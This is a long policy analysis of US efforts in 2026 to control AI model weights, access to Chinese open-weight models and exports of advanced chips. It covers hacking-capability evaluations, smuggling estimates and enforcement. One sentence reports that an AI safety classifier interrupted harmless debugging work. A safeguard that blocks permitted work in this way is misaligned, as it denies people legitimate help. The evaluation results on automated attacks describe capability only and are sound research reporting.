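Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law allowed the ban. A similar rule for weights could let a developer publish after a fixed number of days unless a judge sides with the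 government, much as De Mooy proposed for closed models. However, the government might miss the deadline for a dangerous model, and a developer can't take back published weights after a late ruling the way a cinema can stop showing a film.

### Whether the encryption precedent fits

The encryption controls are a poor guide to whether the government can control closed weights, though Cody treats them as evidence that controls on AI models can't work. Academics had published the mathematics behind PGP years before its release, and a good programmer anywhere could turn it into working software. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a paper, so a rival has to pay for its own training run or get the weights from one of the few companies that hold them. Those companies want to keep the weights secret, whereas Zimmermann wanted everyone to have PGP.

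The encryption controls also had more effect than Cody suggests. Large American software companies obeyed them, and for several years foreigners got web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. This did lasting harm, because many websites went on supporting the weak version, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it. Still, the government could control what a few big companies shipped, even while PGP circulated freely. It is in a similar position with frontier weights until somebody publishes them, after which they are as easy to copy as PGP was.

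### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or control the machine. The main targets were companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Cody recalls that the definitions were so vague they also covered the tools security firms use to test their customers' defences. Researchers and companies objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

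After the events Cody describes, the member countries narrowed the controls in 2017, and in 2021 Commerce issued a new version with an exception for much ordinary security work. The United States took eight years to apply a control it had agreed to in 2013. A similar delay would defeat a control on AI, because eight years before 2026 the best language models could barely write a coherent page.

Definition is less of a problem for weights, because Commerce can name a model or set a training threshold, and a company knows whether it has the file. The overlap between attack and defence, which undermined the first intrusion rule, is more of a problem for controls on a model's answers. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, interrupted harmless debugging.

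Getting other countries to adopt the same controls would be harder. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so a common rule on weights would need the consent of Russia, which is a member, and still wouldn't bind China, which isn't. The United States can control the closed weights of American companies by itself, but a developer in any country can publish an open-weight model for the whole world to download.

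## Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so people whom Anthropic or OpenAI turn away can use one of those instead. This limits what any control on American models can achieve. A hacker who loses access to the best model uses the next best one he can get, so the control sets him back only by the difference in capability between the two.

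That difference can shrink suddenly. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order against Anthropic. The next best model may also be American, as GPT-5.5 was in June. But Washington can ask OpenAI to hold back a model and has no such influence over Z.ai.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding the older American model that a new Chinese model roughly matches and counting the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026), as Commerce's testing centre was then called, compared GLM-5.2 with American models this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from UK AISI, the British institute that helped test Fable 5, covers only hacking. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

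| Estimate by | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 (April) | General | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | just under 7 |

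The estimates of the gap in general ability disagree partly because researchers convert scores into months in different ways. Epoch AI's estimate of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

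*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether it is counted from the American model just above or the one just below. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

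Other measures make the gap look much smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. This is consistent with the estimates in months, because a small difference in score can take months to make up.

Then, on July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites in tests run by Arena, which asks people to vote between two models' answers. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the scores as 1,679 for Kimi and 1,631 for Fable 5. On Arena's scale, a 48-point lead means voters would choose Kimi about 57% of the time.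 Kimi also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40% less.

The results are impressive, but the headline overstated them. Asking people which websites they prefer is a narrow test, and the government's tests of Kimi a week later produced quite different results.

### The gap in hacking ability

The British and American testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together. One of the two tests described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi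 did not do so on any.

The other test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the British institute had used on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times.

An attacker can make up some of that difference by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work less well against a real network, where a failure may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

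The testers also turned off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal choosing between Fable 5 as Anthropic sells it and Kimi K3, the practical gap is therefore smaller than in the tests, and he might well prefer Kimi.

The British institute found that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave less weight to its simulated networks than to its 70 short tasks, because it has only a few networks. Attacking with open-weight models was also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

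The institute warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within a couple of months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 apparently had. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model.

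In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this in a joint report with the House select committee on China, and concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That is only just correct, since Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back as too dangerous about five months earlier, a gap within the British institute's range. American models had also improved, and by early September OpenAI had released the first model it rated at its highest level of cyber risk.

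Some tests had shown Chinese models catching up even earlier. On July 1, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted Mythos at finding flaws, based partly on tests by the security company Semgrep. This is consistent with GLM-5.2's poor results on ExploitBench, because finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack.

Attackers may not need a frontier model, and a lead at the frontier does little to protect targets they can already breach with older models. The House committees cite public reports that an intruder used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, in late September and early October. DeepSeek's models were not the best available for hacking, even among Chinese ones.

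### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 revived an argument that the administration had already had in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials had drafted or discussed that year:

- putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List
- publishing a security warning, from the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models
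- issuing an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- writing Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers to protect supply chains

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and people familiar with the discussions said the government was also considering procurement rules and public pressure on companies. David Sacks objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One source told Axios that every three to five months these labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he hadn't taken part in any conversation with officials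 about a ban.

Within days the administration had settled on a position that did not oppose open models in general. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation, while the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

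Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought new Entity List additions seemed certain, but they didn't come, probably partly because of trade. A month before Kimi's release, the government was holding back a listing of DeepSeek because of trade risks, according to a report carried in MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A government committee had approved some additions that Commerce had not published.

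### The disclosure proposal

In November, officials were considering a much milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

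The main example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen model. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States, which keep its data separate. This answers the worry that customers' data might reach China, but it doesn't rule out a hidden fault in the model itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own systems.

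A disclosure rule would put the most pressure on companies whose customers might object to Chinese models, and less on a firm that uses Kimi to sort internal paperwork. Officials would also have to decide how much retraining it takes before a model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. The government might also have Chinese models to disclose, since Reuters found in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations was running a model from Alibaba.

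### What the government has adopted

The restrictions in force apply mainly to the government's own use. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, is the first statute to ban specific foreign AI products, and it names DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. According to ETO AGORA's summary, the ban covers the Pentagon and defence contractors, and the defence secretary can grant waivers for research and testing. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

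On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued a security warning, but about a different danger from the one officials had discussed in 2025. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The warning mainly helps the American laboratories that these companies copy, and it doesn't stop Airbnb from using Qwen.

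Congress is considering broader bans. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, would bar the whole federal government from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten Chinese developers and to models substantially derived from theirs. Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

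Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. By late November, the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its open-weight models, and neither the liability order nor the supply-chain rules had been issued.

### What each measure could enforce after a download

Officials can't recall a published model, and they can hardly tell who is running it on private, offline computers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. But large models need a lot of chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so most people who want to use it need somebody else's data centre. GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, is much easier to run privately because its 320 billion weights fit on three.

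A liability order would work quite well against Kimi because the companies that host it for American customers are easy to identify and have assets that a court can seize. No host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so cautious hosts would drop Chinese models, and the order would amount to a ban for customers who depend on them. Large companies could still run the model themselves, and hosts abroad could serve everyone else.

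The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so a listing wouldn't stop them from downloading a model the company has published. Axios reports that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu is already on the list, and the chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, has said publicly that Coinbase runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its products. A listing could still make it harder for a developer to buy American chips. Financial sanctions would go further, because they would forbid Americans to do business with the developer at all.

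Procurement rules have a better chance of working, because the government can make contractors certify which models they use, demand records and stop paying those that lied. Tracing a model's origin is difficult, though. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a contractor that buys such a product may not know which model underlies it. The Senate bill tries to cover derived models by including those made through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. An inspector who can compare two sets of weights has a fair chance of recognising a fine-tuned copy. Distillation is harder to prove, because the distilled model has its own weights and resembles the original only in how it answers.

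A disclosure rule would also work mainly on companies that care about their reputation. Officials could check some disclosures against what engineers and executives post, and employees could report false ones. The House committees found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track, so even incomplete disclosure would give the government some useful information. Companies would be free to ignore a warning, though it may persuade their lawyers.

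None of these measures would affect a criminal running GLM-5.3 on his own server. They also apply mostly to Americans, and Commerce was not trying to keep Fable 5 from Americans in June. A government can reduce its companies' dependence on Chinese models by banning them at home, but the models remain available abroad as a substitute.

### Whether controls drive users to Chinese models

Critics of the June order argued that it would send customers to China. Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) relayed this concern from CNBC on July 1. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cites experts who thought that deciding access "on the fly" was weakening Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad. The British institute notes that open weights have a related advantage, since a provider can't change or withdraw a model that its users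 already hold. A foreign hospital, for example, had good reason to value this after the June order.

The House committees were examining whether American cyber defenders have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to an unnamed aide quoted by Slashdot. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off an attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

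The reply is that a few months' lead is worth having, particularly in cybersecurity, where four months is enough to fix many software flaws. The British institute describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

This is a convincing argument for giving defenders early access, but it doesn't justify every restriction. The lead helps only if defenders can use it, and the June order took Mythos 5 away from them for two weeks. The lead also matters less for ordinary business, since a travel company gains very little from getting a slightly better chatbot four months early.

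Chinese models may also become less dependable. The House committees say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would affect future releases, but the weights people have already downloaded would keep working.

Americans are using Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter ranks models by tokens used, and low prices encourage people to use more tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, so a dollar buys about 57 times as much text from DeepSeek. Coinbase's AI spending fell by nearly half after it turned to Chinese models, even though it used far more tokens. The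 ranking also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Known adopters mostly cite price as the reason for their choice, and the House committees also cite cost, along with customisation and performance close to the frontier. Some of these companies switched before there were any access controls to avoid. The committees were already asking about Airbnb and Anysphere on April 29, six weeks before the order against Anthropic, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The adoption data therefore support the claim that Chinese models are a real substitute, but not that American controls caused the shift. Evidence for that would have to show whether the customers who lost Fable 5 in June, especially foreign ones, stayed away after July 1.

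## Keeping advanced chips out of China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai give their models away, but they need advanced chips to train the next ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Smuggled chips probably supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even though chips should be the easiest part of AI to control because nobody can copy them like a file of model weights.

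### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's designs, and two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make much of the fast memory that goes with them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which is a lot to track. But each finished chip can be in only one place at a time, has a serial number, and normally travels in a server that weighs more than 100 kilograms.

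BIS can see less at each stage of a chip's journey. It can see most at the start because Nvidia keeps sales records and has to answer to American investigators. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

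Next, a manufacturer such as Supermicro or Gigabyte builds the chips into servers and sells them to a distributor or cloud company. American rules still apply to a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, but American customs has no record of the shipment. BIS hears about it beforehand only if the seller needs a licence. Before November 2026, a sale to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally didn't need one unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or on the Entity List. The rule BIS issued that month, mainly to restrict remote access, also added licence requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high.

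Someone has to visit the data centre and count the servers to confirm that they are there. A visit shows where they are only on that day, and the owner can move them the following week.

If the owner resells restricted chips to a buyer in China, BIS can see almost nothing. Selling them isn't illegal there, so dealers advertise, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 of them. American officials learn about particular machines from informants, journalists and stray documents. In November 2026, for example, Chinese records showed that somebody had used a system with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of about $14 million in Shanghai (Radar Digital, *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia*, 2026). Bloomberg traced the system to Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026), which then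 said it had shipped the system to a customer in Malaysia. Investigators can therefore trace a chip's route quite well once they have found the chip.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so stayed within the rules. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024, BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which made it harder for China to build its own AI chips.

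The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export licensing to the whole world. It let 18 close allies buy freely, continued to refuse China and other arms-embargoed countries, and capped sales to all other countries. The basic cap was the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022, per country over three years. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and countries it trusted. The caps never took effect because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

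The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 2025. In April, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, after Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

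### What Nvidia can sell to China

As of December 2026, Nvidia and AMD can apply for licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS still generally refuses licences for better chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the permitted chips as just below the frontier.

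BIS reviews each application to export H200 chips to China under the rule it issued in January. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. For each product, the total computing power it sends to China can't exceed half of what it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to keep military users away from them. The government also collects a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

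Up to one million chips could qualify, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculated that maximum sales would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected level for 2026. IAPS also doubted that anybody could enforce the limits on military use once the chips had arrived. This is a serious weakness because BIS relies on the buyer's own procedures and can't inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation.

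Actual sales have been small. Erich Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Trump allowed the sales (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). That is 4% of the number IFP thought possible. An H200 counts as one H100 by the usual measure of computing power, so the licensed sales were also far smaller than researchers' estimates of smuggling in the two years before them.

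### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a single newer chip can count as two or more.) The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the top of that range is right, most of China's AI computing power came from smuggled chips.

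The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips reported missing in indictments or news articles, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives a median of 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The range for each method is the spread of results from repeating the calculation many times with different plausible values for every uncertain number.

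The most uncertain number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose 200,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China. If journalists and prosecutors detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is 250,000, but if they detect 10%, it is two million. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. Tax evasion is not a very close comparison, since it doesn't involve moving heavy servers across borders, but better data on undetected smuggling is hard to find.

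Two companies also dominate the known cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit and later said it had mostly located. Without Megaspeed, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also took part of its method from CNAS, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

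Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is what one would expect if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials and importers had no reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials.

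### Prosecutions

Prosecutors have proved much less than researchers have estimated. The main cases differ in size and in how far they have got:

| Case | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal, according to which the chips are thought to have reached China |
| Supermicro employees | About $2.5 billion of servers | US charges, including against a co-founder in March 2026 |
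| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 chips | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Taiwanese network | 74 servers delivered, 56 intercepted | Indictments reported in December 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips | US investigation; the company denies smuggling |

The US indictment in the Supermicro case alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that brokers diverted most of the servers in the scheme there. Prosecutors say the employees sold the servers to a company that had nowhere to use them. Citing press reports, Grunewald identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

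The Taiwanese case involves the B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) reports that the servers were worth $4 million to $5 million each and that authorities intercepted the 56 because of problems with their documents. Checking paperwork therefore stopped 43% of the servers in the case. But the 74 that got through were worth at least $296 million, so the smugglers could afford to lose some.

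In a typical scheme, a little-known company, usually in Southeast Asia, orders far more chips than its business could need, and intermediaries pass the servers on. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit networks, also found Chinese universities acquiring restricted chips. Some of the intermediaries come from unrelated industries. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, a subsidiary of an internet alcohol retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents the servers to Moonshot in China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

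### Whether Blackwell chips reached China

In the fictional scenario *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the argument over smuggling becomes a political crisis in November 2026. Leaked intelligence shows that American officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, admits to an affair with her and resigns on November 12. The board reinstates him on November 23 after talks with senior officials. President Trump telephones him twice in between.

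Most of the facts about Megaspeed are undisputed. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and it rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told senators this was because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" during inspections (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Stanciuc writes that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cutoff. Evidently, a chip maker can't keep its chips from a buyer just by refusing to sell to it when other companies trade in servers containing those chips.

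No one has proved that Megaspeed sent chips into China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips, and 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Beijing denies that she worked for its intelligence services.

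When BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't state that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

The evidence that some Blackwell chips reached China is better and doesn't depend on Megaspeed. Gigabyte has accepted that it built the system in Shanghai, which contained 72 Blackwell chips, and Taiwanese prosecutors have described deliveries of chips from the same generation. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) is weaker evidence. It reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, but the developers could have rented those chips abroad.

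Kevin Hassett still treated the question as open when he spoke to CNN on November 29. He played down the harm because he expected better chips to replace any that had reached China. *White House Downplays Nvidia Chip-Leak Risk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hassett also denied that Commerce had delayed listing Megaspeed, saying the department had referred the case to the Justice Department over a year earlier. According to press reports, Commerce paused its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Both accounts can be true, because a referral doesn't prevent Commerce from listing a company.

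Hassett's point about obsolete chips is weak because a chip two generations behind the newest in the US is still better than anything a Chinese company can buy at home. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026 has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A Blackwell chip smuggled into China this year will probably be worth having there until the end of the decade.

Huang went further than Hassett. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips to China, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was responsible. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to investors and the public, which he denied. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that Nvidia never knowingly sold to a customer it believed was diverting chips,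 and that no company can stop smuggling alone. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS has had 500 to 600 employees in recent years, and AI chips are among the thousands of items it regulates. In 2025 it had about a dozen officers stationed abroad to check how foreign buyers used American goods, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed's servers alone were supposed to be spread across data centres run by at least eight operators.

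The $122 million enforcement budget has to cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. It equals the price of about 30 smuggled servers in the Taiwanese case. The $301 million that BIS has requested would pay for many more inspectors, but they would need time to learn the work and permission from host governments to carry out inspections.

Some checks don't require an on-site inspection. Anyone comparing OBON's orders with Thailand's electricity supply to data centres could have seen that something was wrong. BIS could require sellers to make that comparison before any large shipment and to ask for proof that the buyer has a building with enough power. A determined smuggler would forge the proof, but prosecutors could use the forgery as evidence of intent, and the Taiwanese interceptions show that checking ordinary paperwork can catch smugglers.

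### Chips that report their location

Several members of Congress want exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would help with inspections. The Chip Security Act would require this, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. The chip contains a secret digital key. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the computer measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip registered in Malaysia could answer a computer in Singapore in that time. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner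 can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

This would have been quite effective against the Shanghai system. Within days of the system leaving Malaysia, its chips would have answered too slowly or not at all, and Gigabyte or BIS could have asked the customer why. If chips stopped answering, one overworked officer in Singapore would know which data centre to visit first. Their silence would not prove smuggling, because data centres lose power and some owners keep their networks offline for security.

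The method can't easily tell whether a chip is in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, which are next to each other. Somebody who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. The method would also do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, and it wouldn't catch a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

Nvidia has opposed compulsory mechanisms. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of outside control is a flaw that hackers and hostile governments would exploit, and he compared the idea to the Clipper Chip of the 1990s. Such mechanisms could also hurt Nvidia's sales. A few days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and customers in other countries might not want a chip that sends information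 to the US government either.

Reber's argument is strong against a "kill switch", which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. It is weaker against a chip that only reports its location, since a hacker who broke that system would learn where a data centre is but not what it is computing. Nvidia has also weakened the technical objection by developing Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Huang told senators would help to detect smuggling. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Smugglers would not install it, so it would work as a control only if Nvidia or the government made it a condition of sale.

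### Whether the controls have slowed China

China has far less computing power than it would like. David Feith, a former Trump national security official, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips its companies can use abroad. Nvidia will ship about eight times that much computing power this year alone.

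Critics reply that the controls have pushed China into making its own chips. The Cipher Brief argues that they promoted self-reliance and a separate "innovation ecosystem". The newsletter AI Central puts more blame on Washington's policy reversals, which showed Chinese planners that they could lose American chips at any time. There is evidence that China is shifting to its own chips. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will probably make 1.5 million in 2026, and Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

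But those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents. The CFR, an American think tank, reached a similar figure even with assumptions that favored Huawei, and expected Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027.

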